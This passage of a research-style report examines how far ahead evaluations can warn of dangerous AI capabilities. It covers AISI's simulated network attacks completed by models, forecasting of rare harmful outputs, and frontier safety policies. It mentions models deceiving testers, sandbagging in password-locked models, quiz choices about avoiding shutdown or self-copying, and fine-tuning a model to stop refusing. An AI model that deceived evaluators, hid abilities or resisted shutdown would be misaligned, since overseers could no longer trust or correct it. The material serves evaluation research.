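When the AI model reaches y*, the exponent is zero, so P is also zero. The tests therefore always detect the crossing late. By the time the model is one level past y*, tests with a sensitivity of 2 have detected the crossing in 86% of cases, and tests with a sensitivity of 0.5 have detected it in 39%.

In the worked case, the alarm level is 5 and AI models become more dangerous by one level per period. One set of tests is four times as sensitive as the other. Bova and colleagues then repeat the calculation with few tests for anything above level 6. Sensitivities of 2 and 0.5 reproduce their results:

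| Sensitivity of the tests | Average delay (periods) | Chance of missing the crossing altogether |
|---|---|---|
| 2 at every level | 0.5 | under 0.01% |
| 0.5 at every level | 1.5 | 8% |
| 2 up to level 6, then 0.1 | just under 0.5 | 9% |
| 0.5 up to level 6, then 0.1 | 1.27 | 41% |

The delays count only crossings that the tests eventually detected, so the delay in the last row looks shorter than the one in the second. When the tests above level 6 thinned out, the weaker tests missed the crossing about five times as often, although nothing had changed between levels 5 and 6. An alarm at level 5 therefore depends partly on tests for abilities well above that level.

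Bova and colleagues conclude that testers should divide their budget between tests for abilities close to what they think current models have and tests for dangerous abilities. If they run only the first kind, their estimates fall further and further behind. Testers who look only for dangerous abilities cannot see models approaching them, and may cut their budget because nothing seems to be happening.

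The same formula can be used to estimate how much testing for a precursor would help. Suppose the alarm is set to go off at a precursor on level 5, and harm becomes possible at level 7. The more sensitive tests would detect the precursor in time in 98% of cases, and the less sensitive ones in 63%. If harm became possible at level 6, the figures would be 86% and 39%. A wide gap can make up for weak tests, but a developer could rely on this only if it knew both the size of the gap and the sensitivity of the tests.

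So far nobody can supply those numbers. Bova and colleagues found it difficult to infer how sensitive evaluations by Apollo Research and METR were. The mathematics also assumes that dangerous abilities lie on a single scale, so that a model always passes level 5 on its way to level 7. Barnett and Thiergart dispute something close to this assumption. The calculation helps estimate how late a warning would come if precursors exist, but it is not evidence that they do.

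### An attack in 32 steps

The theory can be compared with a real series of results in computer security. AISI's simulated attack on a company network, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes the network as about 20 machines in four sections. The AI agent starts with no passwords and has to find weaknesses, steal login details and move from machine to machine until it reaches a protected database.

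Precursors should be relatively easy to see in this test. Experts arranged the weaknesses in a sequence, so a model that finishes the attack will normally have passed the halfway point first. The test also gives credit for partial progress, so evaluators can see a model improving long before it succeeds.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. The table combines figures from that evaluation with later results. Each model could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

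| Model | Date | Average steps completed | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 11 | none |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | none |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 (open weights) | June 2026 | 11 | none |
| Kimi K3 (open weights) | July 2026 | 17 | 1 of 10 |

The dates come from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which also found that GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5. NIST, the US standards agency, gives the averages for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Older models did much worse. The line for GPT-4o on AISI's chart flattens out early, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

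### Did partial progress give a usable warning?

There was a warning, but its useful part was short. One model got a third of the way about five months before a model finished, and another got halfway only about two months before that model finished.

Anyone who extrapolated from the averages would also have predicted the first complete attack too late. The best average rose by five steps from November to February. At that rate, it would have taken until nearly the end of 2026 to rise the remaining 16. The first complete attack came in April because some of a model's attempts can complete all 32 steps before its average reaches 32.

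Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps over ten attempts, or 220 steps in total. Its three complete attacks account for 96 of these, so the seven failed attempts averaged about 18 steps each, only about two more than the average for Opus 4.6. Kimi K3 averaged just one step more than Opus 4.6, yet it finished once. A model that gets past a difficult stretch may be able to finish, as in the earlier example of a task with one step much harder than the rest.

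Even when a model clearly stops at a particular step, the reason can be hard to determine. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. AISI says the result does not show whether the model lacked the security skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. A little extra training might take it much further at once if it lacked one skill, but progress would probably be slower if it had trouble with long plans.

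Another AISI simulation, Cooling Tower, involves an industrial control system. The first version of Mythos Preview failed it but got stuck in the ordinary office-computer sections, so the failure showed little about its skill with industrial equipment. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of the same model completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10, up from 3. Someone who had treated success on the company network as an early warning of danger to industrial systems would have seen both scores rise in a single update, with no new model release.

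AISI's shorter security tasks, which each test one skill in isolation, gave an earlier sign. According to AISI, models could do apprentice-level tasks in 2023 but did not complete any expert-level ones until April 2025 or later. The separate skills therefore appeared up to a year before a model combined them into a complete attack. A company can improve its defences in a year, but the expert-level results did not show whether it would have one year or three.

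Whether the warning was usable depends on who needed it. Two months may be enough for an evaluator to start building harder tests, or for a developer to plan a restricted release. Anthropic initially limited Mythos Preview to about 50 companies, though it could base that decision on tests of the finished model rather than on precursors. But two months is very little time for thousands of organisations to repair poorly protected networks.

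Those organisations get a second warning when a closed model can carry out an attack, because they can expect an open model to follow. AISI measured this delay at 4 to 7 months for recent models, down from 6 to 10 months during most of 2025. Kimi K3 completed its attack roughly four months after Mythos Preview did. This warning is better founded than one based on partial progress, because one model already has the dangerous ability, but it doesn't help with the first model to gain that ability.

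### A network with no planned route

A complete attack in the simulation does not mark the point at which real harm begins, because the simulated network has no staff defending it and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

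AISI has since built harder simulations. Its paper *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes one, Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol had completed the older attack in seven of ten attempts but never solved Zero Energy. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every run they completed. AISI tested these models with their security safeguards switched off.

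In hindsight, GPT-5.6 Sol's success on the easier network in June was a sign that GPT-6 Astra, released by September, would succeed on the harder one, Zero Energy. At the time, Sol had failed every attempt at Zero Energy, and those failures did not show whether the next model would succeed or whether it would take several more. The new models also found routes that AISI had not planned. Without a planned route, testers cannot be sure which partial results a successful attack requires, so the main advantage of the 32-step test is lost.

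### Skills in biology

AISI's milestones in chemistry and biology are less suited to this kind of comparison because they test separate skills, whereas the network attack measures how far a model gets through one long task. Models now outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory procedures and troubleshooting experiments, but these results don't show how much of a dangerous project a model could help someone finish.

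A comparable series for biology would have to follow the same project from planning to a working result and count the stages people completed with each new model's help. Some of that work happens in a laboratory, where a single attempt can take weeks. By contrast, AISI can repeat its network attack ten times for each model, and a full attempt with Opus 4.6 cost only about $85 at list prices.

### How precursors score on the six conditions

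1. *Someone can measure the sign at the present step.* Precursors meet this condition if testers have chosen the right ones. Models completed parts of the network attack months before any of them finished it.

2. *The sign changes early enough to act.* They meet this in part. In the network attack, the warning lasted between two months and a year, depending on which sign one counts. If the precursor and the danger arrive together, there is no warning at all.

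3. *A tested theory or a record ties the sign to the harm.* They meet this only weakly. In a test with a planned sequence, the early steps lead to the later ones by design. Outside such tests, no theory shows which abilities must come first, and the record here ends at success in a simulation, not at real harm.

4. *Testers know the value at which harm begins.* They do not. Step 32 is where AISI's test ends, and a model that reaches only step 16 on this network might still do damage on a weaker one.

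5. *The reading still holds after the test.* It does not hold for long. A later version of Mythos Preview finished the attack twice as often as the first, and AISI expects larger token budgets to raise scores further.

6. *The reading does not depend on the tester's skill or on how the thing tested responds to being tested.* Precursors fail this condition. Testers have to elicit a weak ability just as they would a dangerous one, and for scheming, one of the precursors is the ability to deceive the testers.

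## Can tests on today's model show what its successor will do?

Testers who watch for precursors have to know beforehand which weaker abilities will come first. A flight-test crew doesn't need to know the precursors of flutter, because it can shake the wing and measure how close flutter is. AI researchers have tried four ways to measure how close a model is to gaining an ability: training it slightly, studying its rarest answers, tracking internal changes during training, and looking inside it for abilities it does not show.

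### Forecasting by fine-tuning

The closest thing to shaking a wing is to train a model a little on the task in question. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that this makes an ability appear in weaker models than usual. With more training examples, it appears in weaker models still. They used this pattern to forecast when the ability would appear without fine-tuning:

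1. Take several checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in its pre-training. All of them do no better than guessing on the task.
2. Fine-tune each checkpoint on different amounts of material from the task, from a few hundred examples to the full set.
3. For each amount, find the pre-training loss at which scores start to rise above guessing.
4. Extend the trend down to the handful of worked examples in an ordinary prompt. This gives the loss at which a later model should begin to succeed without fine-tuning.

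Two formulas describe the pattern, and the researchers fit them together:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

E = k × (log D)^α + C

L is the model's loss, B is the score from guessing and D is the number of training examples. The score stays at B while L is above the threshold E, then climbs at a rate set by A once L falls below it. The constants k, α and C describe how E changes with the amount of training.

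Snell and colleagues tried this on OpenLLaMA, a family of small open models. They made forecasts from the 3-billion-weight version and checked them against versions with 7 and 13 billion. The last column compares the compute behind the first model that could do the task with the compute behind the strongest model used in the forecast:

| Test | Subject | Lead in compute |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 4.3 times |
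| GSM8K | School mathematics | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | Grammar | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 1.9 times |

A forecast counted as a success if it came within 0.1 of the true loss, which is a generous margin. Under the 2020 power law, lowering the loss from 1.8 to 1.7 takes about three times as much compute, so a successful forecast could be off by almost as much compute as it was forecasting ahead. But many of the errors were much smaller than 0.1.

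The lead is also short in calendar time. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, better methods alone would eliminate a fourfold lead in about nine months and a twofold lead in less than five. Snell and colleagues point out that OpenAI had forecast some scores from models with 1,000 times less compute, but only for tasks the smaller models could already partly do.

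The most ambitious trial used LLaMA 2, which Meta released in 2023, and a difficult programming test. All three sizes of the model scored below 0.2%. Snell and colleagues forecast that the ability would appear at about 325 billion weights, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. They could not check this, because that would take a larger model trained on the same data. None of their trials involved a dangerous ability.

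### Forecasting the effect of reinforcement learning

The 2024 method ties each ability to pre-training loss, so it misses whatever a model gains later from reinforcement learning. More recently, researchers have therefore tried to predict what reinforcement learning will add to a particular base model. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints from early in pre-training. In general, the more problems a checkpoint could solve at least once in several attempts, the better it did after reinforcement learning. An evaluator can measure this on today's model if the model sometimes succeeds.

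*What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) examined individual problems that two base models solved in at most about a tenth of their attempts. Separate training runs tended to improve on the same problems, so the gains were not random. But the best predictions of which problems a model would improve on came from other models that had already been post-trained. Signals available beforehand, such as the base model's own success rate, were less accurate. The first developer to reach a new level of capability has no such models to use for prediction.

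### Forecasting rare outputs

An unchanged model can also become dangerous because more people use it. The earlier calculation for repeated attempts assumed that every attempt was equally likely to succeed, but some requests are far more likely than others to get a harmful answer, and the test may not include the worst one.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, developed a way to estimate how likely the worst request will be to produce harmful output. For each test request, they measure the probability p that the model gives the harmful output. When the model refuses, an ordinary test records only the refusal, but p also shows how close the model came to complying, much as damping shows how close a stable wing is to flutter.

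The forecast borrows from extreme-value theory, which engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a thousand years from a much shorter record. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in big samples follow one of three patterns, whatever the rest of the data look like. Jones and colleagues assume the pattern called Gumbel. They first convert each probability into a score:

s = −ln(−ln p)

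If only one request in n scores above sₙ, then for large n

ln(1/n) = a × sₙ + b

and therefore

sₙ = −(ln n + b)/a

The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. The constant a is negative because higher scores are rarer. Under this fit, −ln p shrinks by the same factor every time the number of requests grows tenfold.

Take an invented test in which the worst of 100 requests has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the harmful output, and the worst of 1,000 has a chance of one in 10,000. Between them, −ln p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, or by a third. Continuing at that rate gives these forecasts:

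| Number of requests | −ln p for the worst request | Chance of harmful output |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 13.8 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | about 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.7 | about 1 in 15 |

Although the model refused 1,000 requests in testing, the forecast is that a million similar requests would probably include one that fairly often gets it to comply. A tester who saw only the refusals could easily conclude that the model was safe.

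### How accurate were the forecasts?

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base versions, using requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. From samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, the researchers forecast the highest probability of a harmful response to any single request among 10,000 to 90,000.

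The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was about 50-fold, so some forecasts must have missed by much more. Forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates matter most because they make a model look safer than it is.

Those figures are for the probability of one exact sentence. In a smaller trial with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues counted any answer that contained a key term for the substance, which is closer to what an attacker would want. The typical error fell to a factor of about 1.5. But the forecast missed a quarter of the cases that mattered most, those in which no test request had worked more than half the time and a later one did.

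Jones and colleagues also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, under thousands of standing instructions. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average. They acknowledge that a model's choice in a quiz may not match what it would do as an agent.

Of the four approaches, only this one has been tried on a then-leading model and on dangerous subjects. Its main limitation is that it forecasts how the same model will behave with more use, not how a new model will behave, because training a successor changes every probability in the sample. The method also measures whether a model will reveal information it already contains, so it is better suited to testing safeguards than to discovering new skills.

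The forecast also relies on two assumptions that are doubtful in practice. The first is that future requests will resemble the test requests, but a determined attacker changes tactics after each refusal. The second is that the trend will continue. Widely used models answer billions of requests a day, so it would have to hold far beyond the range the researchers checked. A developer could reduce both problems by releasing a model in steps and repeating the forecast with real requests at each one. Jones and colleagues similarly suggest using the highest probability seen so far as a live warning.

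### Internal changes before a sudden ability

An ability that appears suddenly may have been forming inside the model for some time. The best-known demonstration is in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, where Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer network to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours. (On an ordinary 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2.) They trained it on 30% of the possible sums and tested it on the rest. The network soon memorised the training sums but kept failing the others for thousands of rounds of training, until it rather abruptly got nearly all of them right. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

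By taking the finished network apart, Nanda and colleagues found out how it did the sums. It turned each number into an angle on a circle and added the angles, using five different frequencies, or rates of turning. They then went back through the training and calculated two measures:

- *Restricted loss* is the network's error when the researchers keep only the part of its output that uses those five frequencies. It falls as the new method takes shape.
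- *Excluded loss* is the error on the training sums when they remove only that part. It rises as the network stops relying on memory.

| Rounds of training | Performance on new sums | Inside the network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | fails | memorises the training sums |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | still fails | the rotation method forms |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | suddenly succeeds | the memorised answers fade |

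The internal measures started changing about 8,000 rounds before the network's performance did. But nobody could have used them as a warning, because the researchers learned which five frequencies to watch from the finished network. They also say they had no way to predict when the jump would come. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on models' internal workings, reports that nearly all evidence of this kind is still retrospective.

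### A forecast made in advance

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, set out to forecast the emergence of induction, the ability to continue a pattern from earlier in a text, before it happened. If "A B" has already appeared, the model should follow the next "A" with "B". Researchers know that this ability is usually preceded by the formation of a previous-token head, an internal component that lets the model take account of the token just before the current one.

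Howe trained 30 small models that differed only in their random starting weights. The head crossed a fixed threshold a median of 975 training steps before the ability appeared, or about 15% of the training run. A rule based on the models' loss gave only 50 steps' warning. Howe then applied the forecasting rule, unchanged, to new kinds of model and text. The ability appeared within the predicted range in 19 of 20 runs.

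The lead turned out to vary with the training settings. When Howe halved the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the weights, the lead more than doubled. A proportional rule worked better. The ability appeared at about 1.19 times the step at which the alarm went off, so after an alarm at step 5,000 it would be expected at roughly step 5,950. In a further blind test, the ability appeared within a range based on this rule in all five runs.

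Howe also counted false alarms in models that could not learn induction, either because their training text had no repetition or because their design ruled it out. In one artificial language, the previous-token head was useful for something else, and the alarm went off in all ten models that could not learn induction. These false alarms disappeared when the alarm also required a small improvement in behaviour.

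This is the most careful test of an internal warning sign among these studies, but it covers one harmless ability in very small models. According to Howe, the main obstacles to using it on frontier models are that researchers do not know the internal precursors of most dangerous abilities, and that a developer trains a frontier model only once. The developer therefore has no set of 30 similar runs from which to learn how far ahead of the ability the sign usually appears.

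Chance adds to the difficulty. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared ten training runs at each of several model sizes. The same ability appeared at very different times across runs, and never appeared in some of the smaller models. The researchers could make it appear earlier by copying attention patterns, which determine the earlier tokens a model draws on, from a later checkpoint into the one before it. This disturbs the model very directly, but it requires the later checkpoint, which already has the ability.

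A more general warning sign would not require knowing the mechanism behind each ability. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (Billa, 2026) measures how many independent dimensions a model's internal activity uses. This number collapses early in training and then recovers, and for difficult tasks this happens before the model succeeds. In Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion weights, the change came about 49,000 training steps before success on a logical deduction task. For easy tasks, it gave no usable advance warning.

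The long lead is of limited use because the collapse and recovery can be a false alarm. The collapse came at step 32, and the recovery was over by step 1,000. A smaller Pythia model went through the same sequence on the same task, but its score peaked at 28% and then fell to 4%.

### Reading latent abilities from inside the model

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls for research into efficient ways to infer rare or suppressed capabilities. One approach uses a probe, a simple classifier trained to read information from a model's internal activity.

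A probe can find information that a model's answers do not reveal. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a model with 0.6 billion weights answered "yes" to all 1,200 questions in a balanced set, so it scored 50%. A probe of its internal activity classified 89.8% of the same questions correctly.

*Latent Introspection* (2026) came closer to what an evaluator needs, because a model's internal activity pointed to an ability that elicitation could bring out. The researchers inserted a concept into a 32-billion-weight model by altering its internal activity, then asked the model whether anyone had done so. Its most likely answer was "no" whether or not they had, but its middle layers carried a signal that distinguished the two cases. The signal weakened before the output. With better prompts, the model answered correctly up to 84% of the time.

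Probes may also help forecast the effect of further training. *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (2025) studied small models that solve Rubik's Cubes. Models whose probes were more accurate before reinforcement learning gained more from it. But the comparison varied only the amount of pre-training, so that amount might have predicted the gain just as well.

A model can contain information that it cannot yet use. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, tested Pythia models with up to 12 billion weights. Probes could read the answers almost perfectly by step 1,000 at every size, but the largest model's own outputs became similarly informative only at the last checkpoint, step 143,000. A probe that is almost perfectly accurate so early cannot show when the model will become able to use the information. Xun also pushed the models' activity in the direction that the probe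 read, which had no detectable effect on the answers in 43 of 48 combinations of model and checkpoint.

Post-training may connect a pattern already present in a model to behavior the model did not show before. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) identified a pattern of activity in a base model that, when added to the corresponding reasoning model, made it reconsider its earlier work. Adding the same pattern to the base model did not have this effect. An evaluator could have found the pattern in the base model without learning how further training would change its effect.

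Probes also seem to work less well on models that reason at length, as most frontier models now do. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) used probes to predict, before a model wrote anything, whether its answer would be right. For one open model on its highest reasoning setting, a standard probe scored 0.64 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A more complex probe reached 0.76 but did worse on a related task.

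These experiments involved fairly small open models and harmless tasks. Outside evaluators who wanted to try the methods on a frontier model would need access to its internals. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) argues that such access can expose dangerous capabilities that ordinary testing misses, but it also carries the greatest risk that someone will reconstruct or steal the model. Evaluators could reduce that risk by working on the developer's premises or through a restricted connection.

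### Which method comes nearest to a flutter test?

| Condition | Fine-tuning forecasts | Rare-output forecasts | Internal progress measures | Probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Measurable at the present step | Yes | Yes | Only if the mechanism is known | Partly |
| 2. Changes early enough to act | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| 3. Theory or record ties it to harm | No | Partly | No | No |
| 4. Known value at which harm begins | No | Partly | No | No |
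| 5. Still holds after the test | No | No | No | Partly |
| 6. Independent of the tester and of the model's response | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |

Fine-tuning forecasts come closest to showing what a successor will do. Researchers fine-tune a model that cannot yet do the task, measure its response and extend the trend to a stronger model. Howe's forecasts have been tested more strictly, but they cover only a single training run. Rare-output forecasts do better on the third and fourth conditions because they measure the harmful answer itself, but they don't predict what a successor will do.

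Fine-tuning forecasts meet only the first condition. They fall short of the second if the next model uses ten times as much compute, because they look ahead only two to four times. They fall short of the third because they have been tested on only four ordinary benchmarks, and Snell and colleagues do not know why fine-tuning has this effect. It might speed up a change inside the model or merely bring out an ability that is already there.

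The fourth condition is the furthest from being met. Flutter engineers forecast where the danger starts, but a fine-tuning forecast gives only the point at which a model starts to do better than guessing, and real danger could begin well beyond that point. The forecast also fails the fifth condition, because it applies only to successors trained in much the same way as today's model.

Fine-tuning has an advantage over prompting for uncovering abilities, since it recovered most of the hidden ability in many of Greenblatt and colleagues' password-locked models. But it depends on good training examples, which are hard and risky to collect for a dangerous task.

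Developers could test whether the method works for dangerous abilities by trying it on their past models. For example, Anthropic could fine-tune the predecessors of Claude Mythos Preview on parts of a simulated network attack and check whether the results would have predicted that Mythos Preview would be the first model to complete one.

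## How are go-ahead decisions made without a reliable margin?

AI developers mostly make go-ahead decisions by rules they have written themselves. In a frontier safety policy, a company sets out which capabilities would be dangerous, when it will test for them and what it will do if it finds them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve developers. Anthropic adopted the first such policy in September 2023 and included a numerical safety margin, which it dropped about a year later.

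### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic tested for dangerous capabilities whenever a model's effective compute had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, so a model trained twice as efficiently counts as having twice the compute. The tests also had to leave a sixfold buffer, meaning that if a model passed, one with six times its effective compute should still be below the dangerous level. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic also committed to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level.

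The company had trouble keeping to these rules. Anthropic (2026) reports that it finished one round of tests three days late because its teams were still improving their elicitation. Some tests left out basic techniques, such as asking for step-by-step reasoning or picking the best of several answers. In one subject, the testers had not designed their evaluations to establish the sixfold buffer, and they relied on rough predictions because no available technique could produce confident ones. Anthropic thought the risk was minimal while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but expected it might need real predictions later.

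In October 2024 Anthropic changed both rules. The change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that the three-month limit had led teams to test often rather than well, so Anthropic extended it to six months. It also replaced the buffer with informal estimates of how more compute and further research would affect the results, because "the science of evaluations is not currently mature enough" to support a precise figure.

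### How far a clean result has to reach

Suppose a developer tests a model trained with 100 units of effective compute and finds no dangerous ability. Its next test is due at 400 units. Just before then, staff or customers may be using a model with almost 400 units that nobody has tested. If someone then finds a scaffold worth a fivefold increase in compute, that model will perform like one with 2,000 units under the old test conditions. The clean result at 100 units therefore has to hold up to 2,000:

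range = growth between tests × gain from later elicitation = 4 × 5 = 20

If later elicitation gives a twentyfold gain, the range is 4 × 20 = 80. AISI's elicitation protocol lists gains of 5 to 20 times as typical, so neither figure is extreme. Anthropic's sixfold buffer would have left room for a gain of only 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5 times.

An illustration in Anthropic's current policy can help convert these ranges into time. In it, effective compute grows ninefold a year, threefold from more compute and threefold from better algorithms. The policy treats 81-fold growth in a year as double that rate of progress.

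| Gain from later elicitation | Range a clean result must cover | Equivalent progress at ninefold a year | Equivalent progress at 81-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 8 months | 4 months |
| Fivefold | 20 | 16 months | 8 months |
| Twentyfold | 80 | 2 years | 1 year |

Testing more often helps with only part of this. A developer that tested at every doubling would halve each range, but even with daily tests it would need each result to hold over a fivefold or twentyfold improvement in elicitation. By comparison, Snell and colleagues used fine-tuning to forecast ahead by a factor of 4.3 at most.

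### Why the unit is doubtful

Developers can't measure effective compute directly, because they have to estimate how much their algorithms have improved. The estimate depends on which metric they use to compare models. Pre-training loss is a common choice but, as Kaplan points out, it misses the gains from reinforcement learning. By that measure, GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same effective compute.

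The gain from elicitation also varies by task. Davidson and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning on the same scientific text improved performance as much as increasing training compute by a factor of about 5 in science and more than 67 in mathematics. With tests at every fourfold increase in compute, the combined range is a factor of about 20 in science and more than 268 in mathematics.

Multiplying the two factors assumes they are independent, which is probably wrong. AISI found that newer models gain more from extra computation than older ones. A technique that gives a fivefold gain on the tested model might give a larger one on its successor, and the true range would then be wider than a factor of 20.

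The developer would also need to know where the danger starts. A range of 20 is acceptable if a model becomes dangerous at 1,000 times today's compute and far too wide if it becomes dangerous at 10 times.

### The rules in late 2026

The three leading US developers now rely on repeated assessments and judgement instead of a fixed margin. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version as current in December. The other two policies are OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

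| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular assessment | A Risk Report every 3 to 6 months | During development and before release | Before a new frontier model's first outside release | Before a model goes on the market |
| What prompts another | A significantly more capable model, in public or internal use | New releases, with deeper tests from time to time | A later version with materially greater capabilities | Trigger points the developer chooses, such as a date, more compute or new tools |
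| Allowance for later elicitation | No fixed figure | No fixed figure | An alert threshold below the dangerous level | A safety margin, with no size given |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal safety group | An internal governance body | The developer, though the European Commission can request a model's withdrawal |

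Google DeepMind's alert thresholds are the closest thing to a flutter margin. The company sets each threshold so that an alert should go off if a model might reach a dangerous level before the next full assessment. Its testers also try to allow for the scaffolding and extra computation that people are likely to use with the model. But Google DeepMind does not say how large its safety buffer is, and it may move the threshold if a model sets off an alert and the company judges that the danger is still distant.

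The EU code similarly requires a safety margin that allows for abilities that testers failed to elicit and for improvements after the assessment, but each developer decides how large that margin should be.

OpenAI has two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of its main risk areas. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release. A model that reaches Critical also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would be good enough.

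OpenAI applied the higher threshold for the first time in 2026. In August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described preliminary evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might be Critical in computer security. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that it was. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it with stronger safeguards. The company had some notice before it confirmed the result, but that notice came from testing a model that already had the ability.

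Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its framework. The existing framework was still the basis for the company's whole approach in May, when OpenAI (2026) published a separate document relating its practices to Californian and EU law.

### Thresholds that show only after the fact

For AI that speeds up AI research, all three companies define the danger partly by its results. Google DeepMind's lower threshold applies once a model "has been used to accelerate AI development" well beyond historical rates. Anthropic looks at whether AI has plausibly doubled the rate of progress, but also counts a doubling it only expects.

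OpenAI gives two ways to reach Critical, one it labels leading and one it labels lagging. The lagging indicator is a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. The leading indicator is an AI agent that does research better than any human. Such an agent would appear before the faster progress, but it is already the dangerous capability, so detecting it leaves no time to prepare for that capability.

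Even after the fact, the evidence can be hard to interpret. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in October 2026, much of the confidential evidence it saw had several plausible explanations. METR and Anthropic's own researchers were very uncertain about how to combine it.

### Who can stop?

People inside each company make the final decision. At OpenAI, the internal safety group makes recommendations, the company's leaders can reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the result. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission. The board and the trust must both approve a decision if it relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are already as risky. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a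 review of that company's policy, calls the policy's governance section thin and criticises the policy's reliance on internal judgement.

*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR and two other organisations now have evaluators inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's. An outside evaluator who thinks a model is too dangerous still has to persuade the people who built it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested that a new law could let a federal body decide when a company must pause.

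### Training a model for the worst case

If the main unknown is what attackers could later elicit from a model, the developer can try to elicit it first. OpenAI did this in 2025 before it published the weights of its gpt-oss model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment.

The researchers trained the model to stop refusing harmful requests, then used reinforcement learning to make it as capable as they could in two subjects. For biology, they gave it tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For computer security, they trained it on capture-the-flag problems, in which the solver must break into a system to find hidden text.

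The trained model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged below its High threshold in both subjects. It might have been slightly more capable in biology than the open models already available, but it did not advance the frontier by much. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

This is much better evidence than a failed test of an ordinary model. Fine-tuning was the most effective way to recover hidden abilities in the password-locked model experiments, and OpenAI fine-tuned with far more computation and expertise than most criminals have. Such training might considerably reduce the fivefold or twentyfold allowance in the example above.

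Worst-case training cannot remove the allowance entirely. The experiment showed what OpenAI could get out of the model in 2025, but anyone who keeps a copy can train it with the methods of 2030. The comparison with o3 also depends on the accuracy of OpenAI's evaluation of o3. Worst-case training has practical drawbacks too, since the developer needs dangerous training material and must protect the resulting dangerous model from theft.

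### Assuming that the ability is there

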